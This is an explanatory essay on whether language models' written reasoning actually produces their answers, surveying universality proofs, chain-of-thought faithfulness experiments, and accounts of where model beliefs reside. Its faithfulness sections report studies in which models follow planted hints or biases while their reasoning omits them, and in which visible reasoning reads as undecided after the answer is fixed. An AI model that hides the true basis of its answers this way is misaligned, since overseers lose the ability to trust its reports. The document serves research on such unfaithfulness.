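Schuurmans and colleagues also proved a result, their Proposition 1, that applies to every deterministic model with a bounded context. Let $M$ be such a model, and let its context hold $N$ tokens. For every possible row of $N$ tokens, write down the rule

$$x_1 x_2 \ldots x_N \rightarrow M(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_N)$$

These rules form a Lag system. If it starts from the same string as the model, then at every step it reads the same $N$ tokens, adds the same output and moves on by one place, so the two never diverge. The proof assumes that the software puts new tokens at the end of a long string, as in the Gemini experiment. One could also list such rules for ordinary generation, since the number of possible contexts is finite there too.

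Every such model therefore has a complete and exact description that mentions only tokens and rules, with no vectors or weights. The trouble is its length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of just 1,000, the list needs

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

rules. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Nor does the list contain anything like a rule of multiplication. It has one entry for "47 × 8 =" after a polite greeting, another for the same sum after a rude one, and nothing that connects the two.

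Smolensky claimed in 1988 that complete, formal and precise descriptions of intuitive thinking are generally tractable only below the level of concepts. The list in Proposition 1 is a complete, formal and precise description of a language model, but it doesn't refute the same claim about the model, because the list is not tractable and many tokens, such as "appiness", are not concepts. The network's weights are a far shorter description of the same behaviour. A hundred billion weights of 16 bits each fill about 200 gigabytes, and nobody knows an equally complete description in words that is nearly as short, as Smolensky's claim would lead us to expect. Proposition 1 doesn't prove him right, since a short set of rules with variables might still exist for much of what models do, but it doesn't help us find one.

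For Gemini with its 2,027 rules, a short symbol-level list does describe everything that matters. But there the model is looking up rules that someone wrote out for it, and Smolensky's claim was about thinking that does not work that way.

### Steps that must never fail

A universal machine has to get every step right, so small errors add up as they did in the long lists of Tower of Hanoi moves. With 99.9% accuracy per step and independent errors, the probability of getting through 2,000 steps is

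$$0.999^{2000} \approx 0.135$$

In the Lag system, 2,000 steps complete very few moves. With a string of 10 symbols, one move to the right takes 840 steps, so a model with this accuracy would complete it only about 43% of the time. With 100 symbols, the model could make no more than about one error per 1.4 million steps to have an even chance of completing one move.

Schuurmans and colleagues avoid this problem because they could check every pair of symbols the model would ever receive. Nobody can do this for an ordinary chain of thought, which could produce any of an astronomical number of contexts. The theorem that a model is universal covers only one prompt and one way of feeding the model its input, so it doesn't contradict the finding that models of the same period began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

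### Learning to take the steps

The proofs about transformers in general show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Brösamle and Eckstein say this about their own results, giving the example of networks that imitate simple machines with a fixed number of states, which exist in theory but are hard to train. Jiang and colleagues do prove a guarantee about learning, but only for an idealised procedure that favours simple networks.

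Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, addressed training directly, and did so for predictors much simpler than transformers. A linear predictor chooses the next token from a weighted sum of its inputs. Such a predictor can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits $x$ and $y$ is 1. It can do so if it may write one token first. Let it write $h = 1$ if $x + y \geq 1.5$, and $h = 0$ otherwise. It then answers 1 if

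$$x + y - 2h \geq 0.5$$

When both bits are 1, $h$ is 1 and the sum is 0, so the answer is 0. When only one bit is 1, $h$ is 0 and the sum is 1, so the answer is 1. The written token makes this possible because selecting it is an all-or-nothing step, which no weighted sum can imitate. A linear predictor that chains enough of these steps can compute anything that a Turing machine can compute efficiently. Malach proved that it can also learn to do so from examples.

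But the examples must contain all the intermediate tokens, such as $h$, as well as the questions and answers. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens that a problem requires its length complexity. For some problems, a more complex predictor needs fewer of them but takes much more computation to train. In one experiment, Malach trained a network with 775 million weights and no attention to multiply four-digit numbers. It got 96.9% of the problems exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4 in a 2023 test. But the training data spelled out the multiplication method digit by digit, and the vocabulary had special tokens for pairs such as "3 × 5". The written steps made it possible for such a simple network to multiply, which supports the classical view's emphasis on text, although the procedure came from the person who wrote the data.

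### Are untrained networks already universal?

Schuurmans and colleagues ended with a conjecture they describe as extreme. They suggested that a model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer already, and that training on human text only makes its behaviour understandable to people, rather than teaching it to compute.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, set out to prove this. They used a slightly smaller universal Lag system, with 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. An automated search found a prompt with which Llama 4, a trained model, executed all the rules. For untrained models, they froze the random weights and, instead of using a prompt, trained a separate encoder that turns each Lag symbol into input for the model and a decoder that turns the model's output back into Lag symbols. Above a certain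 model size, this training could find an encoding with which the combined system executed every rule. The method worked for transformers, recurrent networks and one less common design.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want. If a trained model fails at planning or arithmetic, they take this to mean that nobody has found the right prompt, because one must exist.

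It isn't clear that the universality comes from the untrained network. Its weights were random, so the information about the 1,857 rules must have entered through the encoder and decoder, which trained on all of them. Listing the rules' outputs symbol by symbol would take about 15,000 bits, or fewer if the list exploited regularities among them. The frozen network does contribute, because the encoder handles one symbol at a time and only the network can combine two. In networks below the minimum size, training found no working code within its time limit. So the random network is a useful component of a universal machine, but calling the network itself universal means treating the code as only a way of reading the network. The comparable code for an ordinary computer is simple and known in advance, whereas this one had to be found by training.

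Even if one accepts the conclusion, universality is too common to explain much about language models. An untrained network with a suitable code has it, and so does Llama 4 with a suitable prompt, but only Llama 4 will multiply 47 by 38 when asked. The prompt that would correct a particular failure might also be too long to find, or take too many steps to run in practice. Lewandowski and colleagues accept that complexity limits what people can get from a model in practice.

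### What the symbols in the proofs stand for

A universal machine satisfies part of Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol system. A description of another machine on its tape gives it access to a process, which it then carries out, so it both designates and interprets. Gemini, together with its prompt and its loop, can do this too.

The expressions that do so, however, are strings of the 262 bundled symbols, not English sentences. To multiply 47 by 38 in this system, someone would have to encode both numbers and a method of multiplication in a form that the 15-state machine can run, then decode the string it left behind. The person who prepared the string would know which part stood for 47, but none of the 2,027 rules would treat that part as a number. The calculation would not use anything Gemini has learned about 47 from human text. An untrained network's tokens have no use at all until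 the encoder and decoder assign them one.

For this reason, the proof about Gemini does not apply to the reasoning Gemini writes when a user asks for 47 × 38. That reasoning has different tokens, in contexts nobody has checked, and the software generates it in the ordinary way. None of the theorems shows whether the model's final addition uses the 376 it wrote earlier.

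## Does the written reasoning do the work?

A standard language model's weights stay fixed while it writes, so the weights and the token sequence determine every activation. Someone could save a half-finished answer as text, load the same model a year later and get the same probabilities for the next token, apart from tiny rounding differences. The text is therefore a complete record of the system's state between steps.

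The text determines the model's activations but doesn't express them, so it may be an incomplete account of the computation. Similarly, the number 1,786 determines its prime factors, 2, 19 and 47, but the numeral doesn't show them, and they have to be calculated. Suppose a model's reply to 47 × 38 begins "Let me work this out." None of these words carries any information about the product. But the vectors at "work" and "out" might already hold an estimate of it, which attention would make available to later positions. The model could then write out the multiplication and still take its answer partly from the estimate.

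Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, a program pairs the list with its reverse, multiplies each pair and adds the products. For 42, this is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. The program needs only the list to continue, but someone who sees only the list can't tell that the program multiplies anything. A different program could compute two numbers at a time and write down only one of them. Another could add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 from everything it reads, so that its list would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Levy and colleagues show that such programs are possible, not that language models work this way. To find out what a model does, researchers have to alter its text or its activations and see whether the answer changes.

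### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the steps

Many later experiments reuse tests from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues gave a model with 175 billion weights eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. Most chains were three to six sentences long.

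In one test, researchers cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for its answer at that point. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences probably didn't produce it. In another test, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer, the share of the population with at least four, is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it computed 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly nearer.

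The table gives results for six of the eight sets. A score of 0.44 means roughly that the answer changed 44% of the time, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
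| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The written steps clearly influenced the model's answers on algebra problems, but on school science questions the model usually had its answer before it wrote anything. Even when the reasoning changed answers, it didn't always improve them. On LogiQA it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

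Lanham and colleagues also had a language model reword the reasoning without seeing the question, and accuracy hardly changed. So the benefit didn't come from a private code in the choice of words, like the added 10 in the Catalan example. When they replaced all of the reasoning with dots, the model did no better than when it answered immediately.

On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of the 175-billion-weight model. On addition problems, the models relied less on their reasoning as they got larger and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues point out that they had no independent way to learn how a model reached an answer, so each test can rule out only one way the reasoning might be unfaithful.

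### What the reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning can influence an answer and still leave out something else that influenced it. According to Lanham and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues studied this in 2023 by giving models worked examples that contained a bias. If option (A) is correct in every example, for instance, a model may come to favour (A). The models' answers followed the bias, but their reasoning gave other grounds for the choice and never mentioned the bias.

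In later tests, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option (C). If the model switches to (C) when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), the rate at which those models mentioned hints they had used was often below 20%, but much higher in some settings.

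Training models to reason seems to make them more likely to mention what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared models on seven kinds of cue. When a cue had changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, the model mentioned it up to 59% of the time, depending on the kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length before answering, mentioned such cues at most 7% of the time for any kind. There was one kind that neither model mentioned.

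How often a model mentions the hint also depends on whether one reads the chain of thought or the answer that follows it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in 99% of its chains and 80% of its answers. These figures come from a keyword search, which doesn't distinguish a passing mention from an admission that the hint determined the answer. The paper's main measure, which uses another language model as a judge, gives DeepSeek-R1 a rate of 74.8%, compared with 95.5% from the keyword search.

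The hint is part of the token stream, so these results don't show that the cause of the answer lies outside the symbols. A complete symbol-level explanation would start with the hint in the prompt. But no written step leads from the hint to the answer, and a reader who looks only at the chain of thought gets the wrong explanation.

### Computing over dots

The dots that didn't help the 2023 model can help a network that has learned to use them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), a small network with 34 million weights had to decide whether a list of digit pairs contains three pairs whose first digits add up to a number ending in 0 and whose second digits do too. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the last three pairs give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

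One way to solve this is to write out the sum of every two pairs and look for a third pair that completes the total. These sums don't depend on one another, so the network can compute them all at the same time, one at each dot, and check them in the next layer. With 12 pairs in the list, the network was right every time when it had dots before its answer. A network that had to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, even after five times as many training steps.

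The network didn't learn this method from dots alone. Half of its training examples had the sums written out, and when Pfau and colleagues trained it only on dots, it did no better than a network without dots. It also didn't learn to use dots from worked solutions in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones. Whatever its training, a transformer using dots stays within TC⁰, the class of problems that a single pass can handle, whereas written steps can take it beyond that class. Dots give the network more room for work it can do in parallel, but they can't hold a result that the next step needs.

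Some recent large models benefit from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", followed by dots or by a sequence such as 1 2 3 4 5, then asked for the answer. On questions of this kind, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, it rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36%. Scrambled sequences helped less. Qwen 3, a model of similar scale, improved slightly on one of the tasks and not at all on addition.

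They then tested whether the vectors stored at the dots held the hidden calculation by moving them from one question to another. They took 500 pairs of questions that asked for different facts but had the same number to add, and replaced the vectors at the dots in one question with those from the other. The dots themselves were the same in both prompts. The other question's answer typically ranked 96th among the model's candidates for the next token before the swap and 11th after it, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer after the swap. With the equations, swapping changed the answer 35% of the time but produced the other question's answer only 6% of the time, so the vectors at the dots carry some of the calculation but probably not all of it.

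These interventions on the activations put the model into a state that its text alone would never have produced. They show that identical, meaningless marks can accompany different calculations, each of which helps cause the answer. In normal use, the text still determines those calculations, because it includes the question.

The same method shows that written steps work differently from dots. Brauer and colleagues compared 500 runs on the equations with dots to 500 with written working. With written working, each intermediate value became readable in DeepSeek V3's activations just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values were spread along the row of dots, in the order they would form across the layers of a single pass. This suggests that DeepSeek V3 solves the equations one written step at a time when it can write out its working, at least when the examples in its prompt lead it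 to use a fixed layout.

### Sampling one sentence again

Cutting reasoning short can mislead in long chains. Suppose a model decides, halfway through, to check its work by another method. If someone interrupts it right after that decision, it will still give its old answer because it hasn't done the check yet, so the decision will look unimportant.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by letting the model finish. For each sentence in a chain, they ran the model 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first group, they kept only the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. If the two groups ended in different answers, the sentence mattered. They tested a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and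 three quarters of the time, using one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits are needed to write the hexadecimal number 66666. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first heading for 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero of the whole number doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal instead. Its chance of finishing with the right answer rose sharply at that sentence, although forcing it to answer at that point would not have revealed the rise. The model then got 419,430, found that this number needs 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with 20, and worked out where the 20 had come from.

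Across all the problems, sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer more than calculations did. Calculations seemed less important partly because the plan before them made them almost inevitable, and the method can't detect the importance of a line that the model would always write. For example, once a model has written that it will split 38 into 30 and 8, it will write the lines 47 × 30 and 47 × 8 in nearly every run.

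This is good evidence that some written sentences affect that model's answers. But it comes from only twenty chains, and Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others, where a single sentence is most likely to make a difference.

### Easy questions and hard questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, came close to testing whether a model that has written 367 instead of 376 goes on to answer 1,777 or 1,786. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On school mathematics (GSM8K), they changed numbers or operations. On MMLU and on BBH (a mixed set of harder reasoning puzzles), they inserted sentences that, for instance, confidently asserted a wrong option or ruled out the right one.

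The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer. The model's normal accuracy on each set is in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

The harder the questions were for Gemma or Llama, the more often a false step led the model to a wrong answer. The kind of change made to the reasoning doesn't explain this. When Jia and Mu inserted false sentences into the GSM8K solutions, Gemma was still led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time. When they changed numbers in a set of difficult multi-step sums, the rate was 64.5%. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for obscure facts about the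 world.

The size of the effect is less certain. On BBH, the automatic scoring counted some correct answers as wrong. Two people who checked a random sample by hand put the BBH rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the paper's own labels, though this was still higher than the rates for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%). Some of the original correct answers on hard questions were also probably lucky, so almost any disturbance could have made them wrong. But Jia and Mu found that wrong continuations reused more of the inserted words than right ones did, which suggests that the models were following the false step and not just being disrupted by it.

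A right answer after a false step is also hard to interpret. The model may never have depended on the step, or it may have read the step and rejected it without comment, as a person might on seeing 47 × 8 = 367. When Jia and Mu asked another model to sort these recoveries into silent bypass and correction, the share classed as bypasses ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded the instructions. Human judgments were closest to the results from the wording that gave 89%.

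DeepSeek-R1's low rates may reflect training that rewards checking, but Jia and Mu used only its longer chains, and its results don't follow its accuracy. All three models are small, so we don't yet know whether the pattern holds for the strongest ones.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar contrast in two much larger models, the full DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They interrupted each model at many points and forced it to answer, and also asked a third model to infer the answer from the text so far. On MMLU, the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the text still read as if the model had not decided. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the forced answers and of the answers inferred from the text rose at more similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010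 on GPQA-Diamond, where 0 means equal rates. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.334 and 0.185. Probes that read the answer from the activations showed the same general pattern.

### The case that it isn't reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to phrases like "reasoning trace" because they imply that the tokens resemble the steps a person would take and that reading them reveals how the model thinks. They consider this a dangerous confusion that misleads users and leads to poor research. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) accepts that intermediate tokens improve performance but denies that they have any meaning a user can rely on. It speculates that they work as additions to the prompt, which would raise the chance of a good answer without being steps towards it. The evidence includes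 experiments, which Levy and colleagues also cite, in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer correctly.

*CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning is readable because working step by step restricts the model to imitating the form of worked solutions in its training data. According to the paper, true reasoning would require, among other things, systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, the ability to work with abstract variables whatever the surface details, an understanding of causes, and success on problems that differ in structure from the training examples.

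Together, these findings make a serious argument that the written steps may not produce the answer. A network trained on human text will write plausible steps whether or not it uses them, so their plausibility is no evidence that it used them. Models can compute while writing only dots, answer correctly after a false step, and leave out a hint that determined their answer. Anyone who reads "1,410 + 376 = 1,786" and concludes that the model added those numbers is assuming that the written step describes the computation, which still has to be shown.

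However, the experiments that support the argument also limit it. Irrelevant reasoning works for models that researchers have trained to use it, but other models may behave differently. In the 2023 experiments, rewording the reasoning barely affected accuracy, while a mistake in it often changed the answer to an algebra problem. If the meaning of the steps made no difference to the model, it would be hard to explain why changing the meaning mattered so much more than changing the wording. Filler also can't replace a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

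Learning a procedure by imitation doesn't settle whether it works. A child learns long multiplication by copying a teacher, and the carried digit on the page still determines the child's answer. It is fair to require that models be systematic and succeed on new kinds of problems, but whether they do has to be tested. Models have done well on some of these tests and badly on others, and calling the process imitation doesn't predict which.

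*Beyond Semantics* also allows that analysis may reveal how the traces work, and cites *Thought Anchors* as evidence. This position is fairly close to that of Newell and Simon, who never required a symbol to mean anything to a reader. The 64 invented marks of Ramji and colleagues, for example, contribute to a model's answers in a way no user can follow. The objection does weaken the classical view's convenient implication that someone can learn why a model gave an answer just by reading what it wrote.

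### When the text explains the answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which the prompt can influence the answer: through the written reasoning, or directly through a shortcut. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that the information that matters for the answer passes through the written reasoning. A chain of thought can agree perfectly with the answer, and even be sufficient to derive it, while the model answers directly from the prompt. Faithfulness therefore also requires that the model need the chain to reach its answer.

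In the 47 × 38 example, if the written lines cause the answer, changing 376 to 367 should produce 1,777. Any other wrong answer would show only that the change had disrupted the model. Rewording the lines should not change the answer from 1,786. If someone changes the question to 47 × 39 but keeps the old lines, the model should still write 1,786, whereas a model that took the shortcut would write 1,833.

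When a model passes tests like these, an explanation in terms of symbols is a causal one. The results suggest that the same model can pass on one problem and fail on another, which counts against the idea that the text is a machine running on the network. A Java virtual machine executes its instructions whether the program is easy or hard. On easy questions, a language model often seems to write out the instructions but get its answer some other way. This goes well beyond the occasional faults that Newell allowed for, because the written instructions stop affecting the answer whenever the network can produce it without them.

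Even when the written steps cause the answer, they explain only part of it, because they don't show why the model split 38 into 30 and 8.

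## Which level holds the beliefs?

Boppana and colleagues found that on easy exam questions DeepSeek-R1 could answer accurately from the start, while its text still read as if the model had not decided. If the model already believed the answer, that belief was not in the written reasoning, and we need to explain where it was. Philosophers and researchers have placed a language model's beliefs in an agent's text, in the activations, in the behaviour of the whole system and, following Newell, at a level above the symbols.

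### Sentences that guide an agent

The first account applies to language agents that keep notes. In the simulated town of Generative Agents, each character starts with a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals, and the scaffold adds its experiences to a growing record in English. The model uses these sentences to write a plan, and the character acts on it. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that agents of this kind have beliefs and desires, and that these are the written sentences themselves, because the agent's architecture gives them the role that beliefs and desires have in explaining what a person did.

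The wording of a stored sentence can't be what makes it a belief. Suppose a scaffold stores the opposite of every task and reverses it again on reading, so the file contains "do not buy milk" and the agent buys milk. A defender can accept this, because on this account a sentence's role in producing action makes it a belief, and the English is only a rough guide to that role.

It is harder to say which level holds an ordinary agent's beliefs. The network may ignore a saved line such as "the shop is closed on Mondays", as models sometimes ignore their own written steps. We can test this by editing the line and running the agent again. But most of what an agent relies on isn't in its files. For example, it goes to a shop for milk even though its files don't include the fact that shops sell milk. Either the agent has very few beliefs, or many of them are held outside its files.

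### A tag for truth

Someone can believe that Paris is in France even while asleep. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, and they call it occurrent while the person is thinking about it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) suggest in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a language model would store dispositional representations in its weights and have occurrent ones in its activations.

Researchers can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by letting the person choose between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is true. This test may not work on a language model, which can't collect the dollar and might not want it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a mechanism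 that tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag to determine what the model writes.

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations without seeing the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Probes could predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. A truth probe similarly learns to output "true" when given the activations for "Paris is in France".

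Finding information in a vector isn't enough to show that the network represents it, because vectors carry a great deal of information that the network never uses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it represents the streets because its owner uses it to navigate. Yetman takes no position on whether a model's representations are beliefs.

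Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a belief, including accuracy, coherence and uniformity, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer, since otherwise its beliefs couldn't help to explain its success. Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If "Paris is in France" is read as true, its denial should be read as false, and "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should get the same reading when its halves are swapped. Uniformity requires the same way of reading the tag to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.

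The last standard, use, is the hardest to check. Suppose a model must recommend one of two similar record players, at $50 and $75, to a buyer who wants to save money. A researcher pushes the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false". If the model now recommends the $75 one because it is cheaper, it was using the tag. In general, though, nobody knows what a model does with its beliefs, if it has any, and a deceptive model benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does.

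Early truth probes did badly by these standards. One from 2023 scored above 80% on common facts, but when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after it had trained on other negated sentences. It had evidently learned something that accompanies truth in simple positive statements. A probe could also do well on such a test by detecting whether a statement is easy to verify online or whether most Westerners believe it. Checking only that the probe's readings are consistent doesn't rule out these possibilities, because most Westerners' beliefs are also fairly consistent.

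There is also some weak evidence against uniformity. In another study, the direction in the activations that separated true from false statements about cities was different when the statements were negated. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have nothing that meets their standards. In that case, they think it would not be very useful to speak of a model's beliefs.

### Paris against New York

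A truth probe usually reads a single sentence at a single moment. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tracked two competing answers throughout a model's reasoning. A typical prompt cites a source claiming that the capital of France is New York, then asks for the capital of France. The model reasons freely before giving a final answer.

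To see which city is active at a given step, the researchers take a vector from that step and insert it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the continuation mentions Paris, they count Paris as present. They repeat this over many layers and positions to get a share for each city. The score is the difference between the shares, and it is positive when the model's original answer has the larger share.

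On factual questions with no misleading claim, the median score was 0.45 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.61 for Llama-3.3-70B. When the prompt included a false claim about the answer, Gemma's score dropped to −0.35 and Llama's to 0.21. Gemma's score was −0.22 when the false claim came from an anonymous Reddit post and −0.40 when it came from an encyclopedia. The model tended to give the answer that had dominated.

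The researchers then strengthened the losing answer by adding its vector to the activations during the reasoning. Depending on the model and task, this shifted the gap between the two answers' final scores in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. A shift counted even if the model still gave its original answer.

This is decent evidence that what is active inside the model affects what it concludes, but weaker evidence about belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to the input, so a representation of Paris counts as one. But only a claim about Paris can be true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence does not apply either, because Paris has no negation. The written reasoning also names both cities, so the vectors may partly record words the model has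 just written. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave the comparison between text and activations to future work.

Brauer and colleagues found that a model's activations were one step ahead of its text on written equations. Boppana and colleagues found them far ahead on easy exam questions, so the size of the lead seems to depend on the problem.

### Poised to be put into words

Much of the processing in a network never gets close to being put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduce the "Jacobian lens", a method for identifying the representations that a model is poised to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. They call these representations the J-space.

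The idea comes from the global neuronal workspace, a theory that the brain processes a great deal at once, but people can report, hold in mind and reason with only a small part of it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the J-space as lying within a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary isn't wholly independent, since they discussed the work with a member of the team while it was in progress, and the work changed partly in response to their queries.

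Gurnee and colleagues report that a model can describe the contents of its J-space, call something up there when asked, and use it to carry intermediate reasoning steps that the model doesn't write down. For example, according to Anthropic, which makes Claude and did the research, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

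An item that many processes can use is closer to an occurrent belief than a pattern that only an outside probe can read. It is also closer to a symbol in Newell and Simon's sense, because one item gives the model access to several facts and processes. But being ready to say "France" is not the same as believing something about France. A model might have "New York" ready because it is about to reject that answer. By Anthropic's account, the J-space plays no part in recalling simple facts, so if Claude believes that Paris is the capital of France, it can usually act on that belief without the J-space.

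Most of the evidence so far comes from the company that built the model, but *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Beliefs read from behaviour

Some philosophers would consider the search for a truth tag unnecessary. According to interpretationism, whose best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain what it does. We have to attribute the two together. Taking an umbrella is evidence that a man believes it will rain only if we also suppose that he wants to stay dry.

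Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs, in reply to the objection that a model merely produces text. Programming agents also pursue a goal over many steps, revising their plans when tests fail. But Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute a single set of beliefs and goals to the model.

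They offer two replies. One is that every conversation creates a separate agent, so an instance that plays chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another instance wrote yesterday. The other is that the model has a stable goal behind all the variation, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. Instability would then be evidence of lying. The second reply is hard to test from behaviour alone, because almost anything a chatbot writes could be an attempt to please somebody.

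Goldstein and Levinstein also list reasons for doubt about agents. Users set the goals, each session starts with no memory of the last, and training produces a patchwork of tendencies rather than a clear order of priorities. The memory point doesn't apply to agents that save notes and reload them. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They expect it to be easier to settle on views like Fodor's, which require internal representations with the right causal role, because researchers can inspect all of a model's internals but have much less behaviour to go on than they have with people.

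### One number behind sixteen answers

Whether a model's behaviour is too unstable for us to say it has beliefs depends partly on how we measure it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient needed a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and how a social science experiment would come out. For each case, they answered 16 prompts separately, three asking for a probability in some form and 13 asking for a yes-or-no decision.

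Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets. In one version, the instruction was to say yes if the probability was above a third. Another offered a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. In the last, a missed case counted twice as much against the model as a false alarm. The bet and the penalty also make yes the better answer when the probability is above a third. Someone with a settled opinion of the probability who followed the instructions and cared only about the average outcome would therefore give the same answer to all three versions.

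Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers. If $p_j$ is the probability that the model says yes to decision $j$, the assumption is

$$\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

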